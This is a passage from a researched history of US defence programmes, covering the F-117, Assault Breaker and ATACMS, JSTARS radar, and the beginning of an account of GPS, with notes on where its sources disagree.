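The Air Force began planning a combat aircraft before anyone knew whether Have Blue would work. In April 1977 it set up an office of five officers in the Pentagon. In October, two months before Have Blue's first flight, it started an $11.1 million study of two designs, one the size of an F-15 fighter and the other a 90,000-pound aircraft. Perry, by then the chief of research, chose to begin with a small attack aircraft. He wanted it in service within four years of the contract, which meant skipping the usual prototype stage.

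| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Myers proposes Harvey |
| April 1976 | Lockheed wins the Have Blue contract |
| December 1977 | Have Blue makes its first flight |
| 16 November 1978 | Lockheed receives the F-117 development contract |
| 18 June 1981 | The F-117 makes its first flight |
| August 1982 | Lockheed begins deliveries to the Air Force |
| October 1983 | The first unit reaches initial operational capability |
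| November 1988 | The Pentagon discloses the aircraft |
| December 1989 | The F-117 first sees combat, in Panama |
| July 1990 | Lockheed delivers the last of 59 aircraft |

Van Atta and colleagues date the first F-117 delivery to 1981, but the Air Force's Air Combat Command gives 1982 in its fact sheet *F-117A NIGHTHAWK (Retired)*, and the Federation of American Scientists gives August 1982. Van Atta and colleagues probably confused the delivery with the first flight, which was in 1981.

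The first unit was ready eleven months later than Perry had planned. The Air Force later told a Senate subcommittee that the schedule had slipped by almost a year after two test aircraft crashed, and that development costs had risen by 53 per cent.

The aircraft was still unfinished in October 1983. The testers had drawn up 48 test plans, but after eight or nine months they realised they could not complete them all in time, so they settled for certifying the basics, such as daytime training, refuelling and the first guided weapons. They went on testing for years and were still completing the last reports in 1992, after the Gulf War.

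### Why it went quickly

Perry held a review every two months and made the decisions himself, without a vote. He told the Air Force's programme manager to report any bureaucratic delay to him, and after he had intervened a few times there were far fewer delays. Brown, the Secretary of Defense, agreed that only technical problems, and not a shortage of money, should slow the work.

Lockheed saved time by using parts from existing aircraft wherever it could. It took the engines from the Navy's F/A-18, the flight-control computers from the F-16, the navigation system from the B-52 bomber and the air-conditioning from the C-130 transport. Its engineers could then concentrate on reducing the radar cross section, where small details caused much of the trouble. For example, the laser and infrared camera needed openings that let their light through but kept radar out. Lockheed first tried a special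 window that cost $500,000 a sheet, and a technician broke one. The engineers replaced the window with a fine steel mesh.

The Pentagon and Lockheed also accepted risks that a normal programme would have spent years reducing. They started production before they had finished testing and corrected faults as they found them. The infrared targeting system had so many faults that a special team worked on it for about a year and 100 test runs.

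Secrecy helped in some ways. Only small subcommittees in Congress knew about the programme, so it avoided the yearly fights over money and requirements, and six Air Force officers were enough to supervise Lockheed. When the Pentagon disclosed the F-117, its officers gave secrecy much of the credit. But secrecy also slowed the work. Each employee needed a clearance, which took several months, and the workforce grew from about 75 to a few thousand. New staff waited for their clearances in a workshop called "the icebox", where they made parts that revealed nothing secret.

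These explanations come mostly from people who ran the programme, and a single success cannot show which of its features mattered most. Lockheed's stealth ship, Sea Shadow, offers a partial comparison. It too was a secret Skunk Works project based on the same technology, and Perry backed it against the wishes of the Navy, which was supposed to buy it. He reassured the Navy by keeping the money for its other ships stable. When the budget for a new destroyer fell under the next administration, Navy leaders took this as a sign that Sea Shadow was taking their money and stopped investing in it, although it had tested very well. Stealth aircraft kept the Air Force's support, which suggests that Currie's bargain over the F-16 mattered at least as much as the secrecy.

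### What the Air Force got

The F-117 was a specialized weapon. It could not fly faster than sound or fight other aircraft, and it flew its missions at night because it was easy to see by day. It usually carried two 2,000-pound laser-guided bombs, which could be useless in cloudy weather. The aircraft had to keep a precise angle to each radar on its route, so planners had to know where the radars were. An autopilot flew most of each mission because no pilot could hold the aircraft steadily enough by hand.

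There were also very few of these aircraft. The Air Force first ordered 20, meant for surprise raids on especially important targets. Perry wanted 75, and pressure from the Pentagon and Congress raised the order to about 60. Lockheed delivered about seven a year on average. The 42 in the Gulf in February 1991 were most of the fleet, and they flew nearly 1,300 sorties in the war without losing an aircraft.

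For its first five years in service, the F-117 was kept out of combat to protect its secrecy. Caspar Weinberger, Secretary of Defense under President Reagan, cancelled plans to send it to Grenada in 1983 and to Libya in 1986 because he did not want to alert the Soviet Union. Pilots lived at a remote base in Nevada and flew at night. Two of them died in crashes after losing their sense of which way was up. The Air Force did not receive an automatic recovery system for the aircraft until late 1990.

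The secret lasted much longer than the people protecting it had expected. Perry had predicted in 1977 that it would get out within two years, and the security officers had aimed to keep it for three to five. The Pentagon disclosed the F-117 because it wanted pilots to start flying the plane by day, when people were bound to see it.

### Tacit Blue and the B-2

After Northrop lost to Lockheed, DARPA encouraged it to keep its stealth team together. In 1977 Northrop won a contract for an aircraft, later called Tacit Blue, that would carry a battlefield surveillance radar. Northrop gave it curved surfaces, which produced less drag than Lockheed's facets and let it stay in the air longer. DARPA describes it as the first aircraft to successfully use curves to reduce its radar cross section.

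Northrop then applied what it had learned to the B-2, a long-range stealth bomber. By the late 1990s a B-2 could drop 16 satellite-guided bombs on 16 different targets in any weather, which made it far more useful than an F-117. But the Air Force did not declare it operational until 1997, twenty years after the Tacit Blue contract and too late for the Gulf War. The F-117, which did fight in 1991, was designed around the limits of a 1975 computer program.

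### The loss over Serbia

On 27 March 1999, three days into NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117 about 20 miles from Belgrade. (Van Atta and colleagues misprint the year as 2001.) The pilot ejected, and a rescue team picked him up.

The Air Force did not publish a full explanation. Senior officers told Air & Space Forces Magazine privately that the flights had become too predictable, partly because NATO restricted their routes and partly because spies in Italy reported when aircraft took off. American intelligence had not located the missile battery. The aircraft probably showed up on radar for a moment when it opened its bomb doors, and the crew on the ground, who knew roughly where to look, fired. These officers had good reason to defend stealth, but their account fits the physics. Radar could still detect the F-117 at short range, so the aircraft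 depended on a route that kept it away from radars.

After the loss, the Air Force continued to send F-117s and B-2s to heavily defended targets, but Navy jamming aircraft accompanied all of them, according to Van Atta and colleagues. The Air Force had partly returned to the escorts that stealth was supposed to replace. General John Jumper, who headed Air Combat Command, insisted that the stealth aircraft did not need the help, but one of his F-117 pilots said he was glad to have it.

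By then the F-117 had been in service for more than fifteen years, and the Serbs shot one down without having a comparable aircraft. America's rivals took much longer to build an equivalent. Russia first flew a stealth combat aircraft in 2010. China first flew one in 2011 and put it into service in 2018, almost 35 years after the first F-117 unit was ready. Both countries could read Ufimtsev's theory and had probably been able to examine the wreckage from Serbia. John Somerlot, a stealth specialist at Lockheed Martin, argued in 2001 that neither a theory nor a piece of coating would help a rival much, because the hard part was designing the whole aircraft, producing it and keeping it stealthy in daily use.

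## Assault Breaker and the missiles that came out of it

The F-117 could get past air defences and hit a bunker, but 59 aircraft with two bombs each could not stop the waves of armour that NATO expected in Germany. Assault Breaker was meant to stop them by using missiles to attack moving tanks far behind the front, without sending a pilot over them. DARPA approved the project in May 1978, six months before Lockheed received the F-117 contract. In December 1982 the project's contractors hit five tanks with five small homing weapons.

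The first F-117 unit was ready ten months later. But the Army and the Air Force never fielded Assault Breaker as a complete system. ATACMS, the missile that came out of it, was used in 1991 without the homing weapons it needed to destroy tanks.

### How it would have worked

An aircraft with a powerful radar flies back and forth on NATO's side of the front and searches the other side for moving vehicles. It sends the radar data to a centre on the ground, where computers combine it with reports from other sensors, such as receivers that locate enemy radio transmitters. This helps the staff judge which vehicles are worth attacking with a missile. A commander chooses a target, and a missile battery fires.

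A moving target will have left its reported position by the time the missile arrives. A column driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres every minute, so if ten minutes pass between the radar's report and the missile's arrival, the tanks will have driven five kilometres. The steps from detection to impact therefore have to be quick, and something has to correct the missile's course in flight.

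The missile starts out on inertial guidance, in which onboard instruments calculate its position from its own movements. This is accurate enough to reach a stationary target. Against a moving column, the radar aircraft tracks both the missile and the tanks and sends the missile corrections. Because the radar measures both from the same place, an error in the aircraft's position largely cancels out.

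The missile does not have to hit anything. It only has to reach the area above the column and release its submunitions, small weapons that find their own targets. DARPA tested two kinds, and both attacked the top of the tank, where the armour is thinner:

- **The terminally guided submunition (TGSM)**, made by General Dynamics, glides a few hundred metres above the ground. It sweeps its sensor across a strip 500 to 1,000 metres wide. When it detects something that resembles a tank, it steers into it and explodes.
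- **The Skeet**, made by Avco, does not steer. It scans the ground with an infrared sensor as it falls. When it detects a vehicle, an explosive charge hammers a piece of metal into a slug and fires it at the target from about 100 metres away.

Weapons like the Skeet cost between a tenth and a fifth as much as gliding submunitions. But gliding submunitions can penetrate thicker armour, and they search about 50 times as much ground, so the missile carrying them can be less accurate.

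### From ITASS to DARPA's approval

Robert Moore, the DARPA official who had put forward the Harvey stealth proposal, wanted to attack tanks the way air defences attack aircraft. An air-defence crew tracks its target and steers a missile to it in one continuous process. If NATO could do the same with tanks, it could attack them before they came within sight of the front line, where a single American company might face a whole Warsaw Pact battalion.

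Moore asked Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to work out which systems this would take and whether it was feasible. The laboratory's Larry Lynn led the study, called the Integrated Target Acquisition and Strike System (ITASS). It involved the Army and the Air Force from the start. It included missiles fired from the ground and one launched from an F-16 fighter, which was added in case Soviet forces came across northern Germany instead of through the Fulda Gap.

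DARPA did not fund the idea at first. Some of its staff objected that ITASS mostly combined technology that already existed or soon would, whereas the agency was supposed to develop new technology. ITASS would also have taken a large share of DARPA's budget.

The Defense Science Board's 1976 summer study strongly supported ITASS. It also warned that the Army and the Air Force would have to depend on each other more than they ever had, and recommended a special management scheme to make them do so. The panel had some interest in the outcome, since one of its members, Robert Whalen, came from Martin Marietta, which was proposing its own missile for the job and later won one of the contracts.

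The change of administration in 1977 caused further delay. Robert Fossum, DARPA's new director, approved the project in May 1978, although he worried that it was "fragile". The system linked several capabilities, and nobody knew how well any of them would hold up in combat. He went ahead because the system might greatly improve NATO's chances against the Warsaw Pact's tanks.

### Why a long chain of steps is fragile

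We can quantify Fossum's worry. If a system works only when all n of its steps succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the system works with probability pⁿ.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Assault Breaker has five steps: the radar finds the column, the ground centre passes on the right target, the missile flies properly, the radar corrects the missile's course, and the submunitions find the tanks. If each step works 80 per cent of the time, all five work only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵).

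GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981) divided the ground-launched version into 11 steps. If each step worked 80 per cent of the time, the whole system would work about 9 per cent of the time. Raising the system's success rate to 80 per cent would require each step to work about 98 per cent of the time.

Firing more missiles helps only with the steps that each missile performs separately. In the five-step example, every missile depends on the same radar search and ground centre. The chance that both work is 64 per cent, so no number of missiles can raise the chance of success above that. A second missile raises the chance of success from 33 to about 49 per cent.

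In a real battle, the steps would also tend to fail together, because jamming or bad weather could disrupt several at once, so the system might work well one day and not at all the next.

### The tests

Congress held back the project's money for fiscal year 1979 because it doubted the management arrangements. DARPA started anyway with funds it already had. It managed the programme itself instead of putting a company in overall charge. The Army's missile command supervised the missiles and submunitions, and an Air Force electronics division supervised the radar. Perry set up a committee of senior civilian research officials from the services, and a steering group to plan how the services would take over the system if it worked.

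The testing had four phases. In the first, engineers checked that the necessary components existed and should perform well enough to make a workable system. In the second, they tested the components separately and in parallel to save time. For example, they used helicopters to fly the submunitions' sensors over targets, and tested the dispensers in wind tunnels and on high-speed tracks. In the third, they gradually joined the parts together. In the fourth, they tested the radar, missile and submunitions together against tanks at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico.

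DARPA paid two companies to compete on each major part.

| Part | Competing designs | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne radar (Pave Mover) | Hughes and Norden | Both tracked vehicles and guided a missile in flight |
| Missile | Martin Marietta's T-16, based on the Patriot; Vought's T-22, based on the Lance | Both reached the required accuracy |
| Submunition | General Dynamics's TGSM and Avco's Skeet | The TGSM hit five tanks in the last test; the Skeet hit none in the final series |

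The radar's software turned out to be much larger and more complicated than anyone had estimated, which delayed the programme by about a year. DARPA had also wanted a version of the homing submunition that used millimetre-wave radar, which works better than infrared through cloud and smoke. That version failed in drop tests, and DARPA ended the effort in 1980.

Several of the final tests at White Sands in late 1982 failed as well. In the last test, five TGSMs directly hit five parked tanks, one each. Van Atta and colleagues date that test to December 1982. Tomes dates it to late 1981, but the Pentagon had planned to finish the ground-launched tests then, and the programme ran late.

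DARPA spent about $155 million on Assault Breaker and the studies that led to it, and about $50 million more on the radar. The services spent nearly $200 million on related work up to 1984. A usable force would cost far more. GAO reported a preliminary estimate of $5.3 billion for the minimum needed to cover the fronts of the two American corps in Germany.

### What the last test did not show

In 1981 the Pentagon told the Senate that the last two shots with each type of missile would test the whole system against moving targets, but the final tests at White Sands used only stationary tanks. The programme was short of money by then. Inertial guidance alone could bring a missile to a fixed target, so the tests left out the target movement that had made radar corrections necessary.

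The test did not use the airborne radar either. Van Atta and colleagues write in their summary that an airborne radar guided the missile, but a ground radar took its place. The aircraft radars had guided missiles in earlier tests, so this mattered less than the tanks being parked. Still, nobody had made all the parts of the chain work together.

The tests were also much easier than a battle. An Army study in 1980 had called the planned conditions "benign". GAO reported that the homing sensors would not face the terrain, weather or countermeasures, such as decoys, that they would meet in Europe. It also reported that the Pentagon planned to simulate the command links, which would have to resist jamming in a war.

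The radar could not reliably tell a tank from a truck. Pentagon officials thought it might need to, because otherwise commanders could waste expensive missiles on vehicles of little value. The designers had also assumed that Soviet armour would travel in certain groupings. Soviet commanders might have spread out their columns once NATO had the missile, but nobody had formally analysed how they would respond.

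DARPA had set out to show that the idea was feasible, and five hits out of five were good evidence that the homing submunitions could work. But one success after several failures was weak evidence for an officer deciding whether to rely on the system in a war.

### BETA and the problem of too much information

Assault Breaker originally included a second project, Battlefield Exploitation and Target Acquisition (BETA), which was to sort the information in the ground centre. The Pentagon expected a European battlefield to contain several hundred thousand vehicles, radios and other objects its sensors might detect. Analysts could not work through so many reports by hand before the targets moved. Officials had more than 50 studies of this problem, but nobody had systematically tried to build a solution.

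BETA's computers compared reports by time, place and type of target, a process known as data fusion. For example, if a radar detected a line of vehicles at a crossroads and a receiver located an army radio there a minute later, the software had to determine whether both had picked up the same unit. BETA was supposed to reduce the mass of reports to perhaps a few thousand important targets, almost as the reports came in.

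The contractor, TRW, underestimated the computing power and software this would require. BETA was late, cost more than planned and did less than planned. It missed the NATO exercise where it was supposed to be demonstrated, so its developers had to demonstrate it in 1981 with data recorded from that exercise. Air Force evaluators later found that it responded slowly and sometimes locked up. Its information was also difficult to share with allies, because not everyone was cleared to see all of it.

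DARPA never connected BETA to Assault Breaker because the two projects ran on separate schedules. The Army and the Air Force wanted different things from BETA, and Perry let each develop its own successor rather than force them to agree. Congress told the services in 1980 to combine their efforts, but five years later an Army general told the Senate that the Army still had no true fusion system apart from a BETA prototype in Europe. That prototype stayed in use into the 1990s, when it supported American forces in Bosnia.

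### Why the services never fielded the whole system

By long-standing agreement, the Army fought the battle near the front and the Air Force attacked targets farther back. Assault Breaker did not fit this division, because the Army would fire missiles deep into enemy territory at targets that an Air Force radar had found. Army officials told GAO they feared the radar would be busy with other missions when they needed it, and they wanted to keep SOTAS, their own helicopter radar, as an alternative. The Air Force preferred to find and attack targets itself, but it would have had to find them for Army missiles.

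Some senior officers did support the idea, including Starry, who now headed the Army's training and doctrine command, and General William Creech, the head of the Air Force's Tactical Air Command. But the services had other spending priorities. The Army was buying a new tank, the M1, and the Air Force was buying F-15 and F-16 fighters. One senior Army general told Moore in 1978, "The Army doesn't like missiles and is anxious to retire the LANCE system."

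In 1981 Pentagon officials told GAO that a shortage of money might force a choice between missiles and aircraft for attacking the rear echelons. That is hard to reconcile with Tomes's claim that Assault Breaker did not threaten either service's existing programmes. By 1981 the planned date for fielding Assault Breaker had already slipped by five years.

Technical problems also justified caution. Before the final tests, General Donald Keith, the Army's head of research and acquisition, told Congress that engineers had not yet made the infrared sensor small enough to fit into a missile's payload together with its warhead. Congressional staff questioned whether so much work remained. Keith replied that turning a working technology into a product was a substantial engineering job, and the long delays that followed suggest he was right.

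Congress had been slow to fund the project but later pressed the services to continue it together. In 1982 the Pentagon ordered them to combine their plans in a Joint Tactical Missile System. Neither service liked the arrangement. A general told a House subcommittee that the programme was "overly restrictive" and would produce something that either did not work or cost more.

The Army soon wanted a missile that its existing rocket launchers could fire. Most of the Air Force's weapons developers wanted a cruise missile, which flies like a small aircraft and could circle while it looked for a target. On 22 May 1984 the two chiefs of staff agreed that each service would build its own missile and that both services would share one radar aircraft, JSTARS. The Air Force withdrew its staff from the joint missile office that September.

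The Air Force was also reluctant about the F-117 at first, but the program was entirely its own, and Perry was in office to settle disputes until 1981. He left nearly two years before the success at White Sands. Assault Breaker required two services to change how they fought, and a steering group could only advise them to do so.

Some European officials also objected, fearing that attacking distant echelons would take resources away from defending the front and that their countries would have to buy American equipment to take part. West Germany worried that ballistic missiles fired deep into Soviet rear areas might set off a nuclear war on its territory. NATO nevertheless adopted the general idea in November 1984 as a mission called Follow-On Forces Attack. The Assault Breaker tests had encouraged its supreme commander, General Bernard Rogers.

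### ATACMS, the missile without the homing weapons

The Army developed its half of the agreement into the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS), based on Vought's T-22. Since before the White Sands tests, the Army had wanted to replace the Lance, a short-range missile that carried nuclear warheads. It made ATACMS fit the launcher of the Multiple Launch Rocket System (MLRS), which it was already buying, so it could add the missile to existing battalions instead of creating new ones. This was probably a major reason the Army came to support the missile.

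The Pentagon approved full-scale development of the missile in early 1986. The first test flight took place in April 1988, and low-rate production began in January 1989. The first unit was due to go to Germany, but the Army sent it to Saudi Arabia in August 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait. That was nearly eight years after the White Sands test and twelve after DARPA approved Assault Breaker. The Army had ordered only 66 missiles by then, and it ordered another 104 in September because of the crisis.

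Army crews fired 32 ATACMS during the war. Their targets included anti-aircraft missile sites, supply sites, artillery and rocket batteries, and bridges. Each missile scattered unguided bomblets of a type the Army had already used in the non-nuclear version of the Lance. The bomblets could destroy trucks, radars and launchers and kill troops, but they were not designed to destroy tanks.

JSTARS, which was still in development, also flew in the war, and Tomes describes it and the missile as working together. But the radar aircraft could not correct the missile's course in flight, and the missile carried no submunitions that searched for targets. It was more dependable than Assault Breaker because it needed far fewer steps to work. It was ready in time for the war, but it could not do the job for which DARPA had started the project.

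DARPA's *Assault Breaker*, a short account on the agency's website, lists ATACMS among several descendants of the programme that the services fielded "with high success". It describes the missile as effective against mobile targets. This overstates what the version used in 1991 could do, since it carried nothing that could follow a moving vehicle.

### The long wait for homing submunitions

The Army postponed the anti-tank version of ATACMS to a later model called Block II. The homing submunition still had to become smaller, tougher and cheaper, and the services disagreed about who should develop it and whether it should use infrared or millimetre waves. The European partners in the MLRS programme preferred millimetre waves. In 1988, six years after the five hits at White Sands, the Army started another project to prove that an infrared submunition could work.

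The Army eventually chose a different weapon for Block II, the Brilliant Anti-Armor submunition (BAT), which had begun as a secret programme in 1984. BAT was an unpowered glider about three feet long. It found a column of vehicles by their sound, then used an infrared sensor to home in on a tank. Because BAT could search a very large area, the missile could be fired without an exact target location.

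The Army first planned to put BAT on a stealthy cruise missile that the Air Force was developing. The estimated price of each missile rose from $728,000 in 1986 to more than $2 million in 1994, and the Pentagon cancelled it. The Army had already pulled out and moved BAT to ATACMS. That change and technical problems delayed BAT by at least three years. The Army received a limited number of Block II missiles with BAT from 2002, twenty years after the White Sands tests, and the programme was cancelled in 2003.

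The Army had started another anti-tank submunition, SADARM, in 1978. Its engineers struggled to fit the sensors into an artillery shell and had to shrink the part that penetrates the armour, which made it less lethal. SADARM was still in low-rate production in 2003.

The Skeet had missed every tank in the final tests, but the Air Force kept working on it and used it in the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon. According to the Assault Breaker entry in the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, each of this bomb's BLU-108/B submunitions carries four Skeets. The bomb did not need a missile, so its parts did not have to be as small or withstand as much stress. The Air Force still took almost 15 years after the tests to field it, and by then the Warsaw Pact no longer existed. An aircraft also had to fly into defended airspace to drop the bomb, which was the risk that Assault Breaker was supposed to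 remove.

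## Airborne ground radar and GPS, both used before they were complete

The airborne radar changed less than any other part of Assault Breaker before the Gulf War. The Air Force and the Army developed it into the Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System (JSTARS), a converted airliner that tracks vehicles on the ground from more than 100 miles away. In January 1991 they sent both test aircraft to Saudi Arabia, although they did not expect to declare the system operational until 1997. The Global Positioning System (GPS), which lets a receiver calculate its position from satellite signals, was also unfinished. It had 16 of the 24 satellites it needed, and the Army had very few receivers.

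Both systems were useful in the war, but in more limited ways than their later reputation suggests. JSTARS found targets but could not steer a missile to them. Soldiers and aircrews used GPS mainly to find their own position, and it guided very few weapons.

### How radar separates a moving tank from the ground

When an aircraft uses radar to find a tank, echoes from the much larger area of ground around it can easily drown out the tank's. A moving-target indicator separates the two sets of echoes by speed.

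It relies on the Doppler effect, which also makes a siren sound higher as it approaches. A radar wave that bounces off an approaching object returns at a slightly higher frequency, and one that bounces off a receding object returns at a slightly lower one. For an object approaching at speed v, the change is

frequency shift = 2v / λ

where λ is the radar's wavelength. The 2 is there because the movement shortens both the outward and the return path. Take a wavelength of 3 centimetres, which is typical for this kind of radar. A tank driving straight towards the aircraft at 30 kilometres an hour (8.3 metres a second) raises the frequency of the echo by about 560 cycles per second. The radar transmits at 10 billion cycles per second, so the change is minute, but electronics can measure it by comparing the echo with the original wave.

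A stationary radar would detect a Doppler shift only from moving objects, but a radar on a moving aircraft also detects one from most of the ground, because the aircraft is moving towards or away from it. If the aircraft flies at 200 metres a second, ground one degree forward of straight sideways approaches it at 3.5 metres a second, about as fast as a slow truck. The computers therefore have to calculate the shift that stationary ground would produce in each direction, then look for echoes that do not match.

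A narrow beam makes this easier, because all the ground inside it has nearly the same shift. The width of a beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the length of the antenna. The JSTARS antenna is 24 feet (7.3 metres) long, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-8 JSTARS*. At a 3-centimetre wavelength, its beam is about a quarter of a degree wide. The apparent speed of the ground varies across that beam by only about 0.8 metres a second, so a tank approaching at 8.3 metres a second stands out clearly.

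The method cannot detect a parked tank, whose echo has the same shift as the ground beneath it. It can also miss a tank driving straight across the beam, because the tank is getting neither closer nor farther away.

### How radar makes a map

For stationary objects, JSTARS has a second mode, synthetic aperture radar, which produces a picture of the ground. A radar can measure distance finely by timing its pulses, but fine detail from side to side is much harder to get because the beam spreads as it travels. At 150 miles (240 kilometres), a beam a quarter of a degree wide is about a kilometre across, so a bridge would merge with everything on either side of it.

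Narrowing the beam to 3 metres at that distance would take an antenna 2.4 kilometres long. No aircraft could carry one, so the radar records echoes from many points along the flight path, and a computer combines them as if a single long antenna had collected them all. Because the radar both transmits and receives at each point, the path needs to be only half as long as that antenna. The aircraft covers those 1.2 kilometres in six seconds.

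This calculation assumes that nothing in the scene moves during those six seconds. A moving truck appears smeared or in the wrong place, so the crew needs one mode for columns moving along the road and the other for bridges, buildings and parked vehicles.

### From Pave Mover and SOTAS to JSTARS

In the mid-1970s the Air Force was developing a synthetic aperture radar for the TR-1, a high-flying reconnaissance aircraft, and DARPA set out to add a moving-target mode. This work became Pave Mover, the radar programme that later supported Assault Breaker. Meanwhile, Air Force crews demonstrating AWACS in Europe noticed that its radar, designed to detect low-flying aircraft, also picked up traffic on the German autobahns, according to Van Atta and colleagues.

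The Army had its own project, the Stand-Off Target Acquisition System (SOTAS), which put a moving-target radar on a helicopter and sent the radar's data to Army ground stations. Perry described it to the Senate in 1978 as "in some ways a small version of AWACS".

In the early 1980s, Congress ordered the services to merge their programmes, according to the U.S. Army's *JSTARS plays critical role in Operation Desert Storm*. SOTAS ended after a review, and Pave Mover became JSTARS, with the Air Force in charge.

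The services, the Pentagon and Congress then took from 1982 to 1984 to decide what the system should do and which aircraft should carry it. Some members of Congress wanted a stealth aircraft derived from Tacit Blue, which Northrop had designed around a battlefield radar. The services objected that it would be extremely expensive and that the mission would cancel out the benefits of stealth. An aircraft that transmits a powerful radar beam for hours reveals its position, even if it reflects very little of an enemy's radar. They chose the Boeing 707 airliner instead and planned to keep it behind friendly lines.

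In September 1985 Grumman won a $657 million contract to develop the system and build two prototypes, which it made from second-hand airliners. The radar first flew on one of them in December 1988, six years after the last Assault Breaker test. That year the Pentagon raised the planned fleet from 10 aircraft to 22 and decided to buy new 707s, because used ones were expensive to refurbish. By late 1989 the price of new 707s had risen sharply, and the Pentagon went back to used ones.

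The services also gave up the function for which DARPA had wanted the radar, steering weapons in flight. Their original requirements for JSTARS included a data link for this purpose. *Joint STARS Does Its Stuff* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) reports that they dropped the link to save money, although the radar's designers had allowed for it. DARPA notes that weapon guidance had already worked in the Assault Breaker tests, so its absence in 1991 was a budget decision.

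### Two test aircraft go to war

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, nobody planned to send JSTARS. That autumn, during an exercise in Europe, Lieutenant General Frederick Franks of the Army's VII Corps used its radar data to find and counterattack an approaching "Soviet" column played by Canadian tanks. The engagement ended with 51 simulated tank kills. Franks then recommended the system to General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf. The order to prepare the aircraft came on 18 December, one day before Grumman was due to close its JSTARS operation in Florida for a two-week Christmas break.

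The technicians had about three weeks. The two aircraft no longer had the same hardware and software, so the team flew one while upgrading the other, then swapped them. They fitted a rudimentary system to protect against attack. In less than ten days they also installed and tested a link that gave the crew the AWACS picture of aircraft in the area. Under the normal schedule, flight tests of that link would not have started until 1992.

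Trained people were as scarce as equipment. The flight-test programme had trained two cockpit crews, but there was no reserve of radar operators, so 30 soldiers and 40 airmen had to learn the consoles quickly. Some of the soldiers were privates the Army took out of basic training. Four of the 18 people on every flight were Grumman employees who kept the equipment running. Each of the six truck-mounted ground stations that received the radar data had a technician from its maker, Motorola.

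The aircraft left Florida on 11 January 1991 and flew their first mission over Saudi Arabia three days later. One of them flew for ten to twelve hours every night of the war, but there were too few aircraft and people to cover the day as well. Crews usually searched a large area for moving vehicles first, then looked more closely at smaller areas on a priority list. They could also respond to requests during the flight and radio targets directly to fighter pilots, who did not have the radar picture in their cockpits.

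Sources differ on the number of flights. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) gives 42 sorties, Van Atta and colleagues give 49 combat sorties and more than 500 hours, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 54 missions and more than 600 hours. The counts may cover different periods. Forty-two sorties is close to one a night over the 43-day war, and the highest figure may include flights before or after the fighting.

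### What the radar found

On 29 January Iraqi troops attacked the Saudi border town of Khafji while JSTARS was monitoring the area. Van Atta and colleagues report that JSTARS detected 80 more Iraqi vehicles heading for the town, and that aircraft attacked and stopped them. But American officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the JSTARS crew reported no reinforcements coming, and that allied commanders counterattacked at once. Both accounts may be true of different stages of the battle, which lasted about three days. In either case, commanders learned during the night, in time to act, whether the enemy was moving behind the front.

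At the end of the war JSTARS tracked the Iraqi columns retreating from Kuwait City and passed the information to the air operations centre, which sent aircraft to attack them. On other nights its data helped an Army rocket battery destroy a group of anti-aircraft missile launchers, and showed rescuers that there was no enemy activity around a downed F-16 pilot.

The radar proved more useful for finding stationary objects than its designers had expected. They had built it for central Europe, where good maps already existed. In the poorly mapped Gulf region, its synthetic aperture mode supplied a good deal of missing detail. Even the moving-target mode helped. It detected barbed wire blowing in the wind, and repeated convoys across the same stretch of desert revealed unmapped roads that Iraqi engineers had built.

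Much of the early praise for JSTARS came from people with a stake in it. Colonel Mendel Solomon, the Army's programme manager, said of the Iraqi units, "Every place they went, Joint STARS saw them." Before the war, Congress had worried about rising costs and delays, and critics had asked why the Air Force needed an aircraft to find Soviet columns that arms control was about to remove. By June 1991, people in Washington expected the Air Force to get all 20 production aircraft it wanted.

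But users praised JSTARS too. Stewart's *JSTARS Arrives in Saudi Arabia* quotes the Army's intelligence chief in the theatre, who called it "the single most valuable intelligence and targeting collection system" of the war.

The U.S. Department of Defense's own review, *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), reports that field commanders wanted more tactical reconnaissance, and that finding and destroying mobile missiles was "difficult and costly". One radar aircraft, flying only at night, could not have given commanders a continuous view of Iraqi movements. The aircraft also had communication delays, because in the Gulf it needed all 16 of the radios it could use at once. Its developers had concentrated on the radar and data links and had never tested it with so many people using it at the same time.

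### Six more years to finish it

After the war Congress wanted to speed up production, but the Air Force resisted. Colonel Harry Heimple, the programme director, estimated that a quarter of the development work remained. Programmers had not yet written the equipment's self-test software, and the Air Force still needed repair manuals, factory drawings, flight simulators, spare parts and a proper self-defence system. In the Gulf, Grumman's engineers had made up for these gaps by flying on every mission. An air force cannot run a whole fleet that way for years, and Heimple argued that finishing the work would let uniformed crews operate and maintain the aircraft on their own.

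The Pentagon approved a first batch of five production aircraft in 1993. Two aircraft, one of them still a test model, supported NATO peacekeepers in Bosnia between December 1995 and March 1996. They flew 95 sorties in a row, and Van Atta and colleagues cite a success rate of 98 per cent.

The Pentagon's director of operational testing judged the same deployment much more harshly. The aircraft broke down too often and did not spend the required time watching the ground. Its engines had trouble lifting it to its normal height of 36,000 feet, and it had not been shown to reach the required maximum of 42,000 feet. Hills hide more of the ground from a radar on a lower aircraft. The aircraft also needed about 11,000 feet of runway with a heavy fuel load, while NATO's standard was 8,000. The two verdicts probably differ because completing a mission is an easier test than meeting every requirement.

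The Pentagon nevertheless approved full production in September 1996. JSTARS became operational in December 1997, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSTARS Wars*, and the last of 17 aircraft arrived in 2005. The Gulf deployment came just over halfway through the fifteen years between the final Assault Breaker test and the date JSTARS became operational.

Airman Magazine's *Airframe* gives the production aircraft's coverage as more than 19,000 square miles and its range as over 150 miles against some targets. The aircraft still could not update a missile's target in flight when Van Atta and colleagues wrote in 2003.

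### How GPS calculates a position

A tank commander who learned from JSTARS that an Iraqi column was 20 miles to the north-east also had to know his own position. That was difficult in a desert with few landmarks before GPS.

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver records when the signal arrives, calculates how long it took, and multiplies that by the speed of light to get the distance. The receiver must then be somewhere on a sphere of that radius around the satellite. Three spheres meet at only two points, one of which is usually far out in space, so three satellites would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock.

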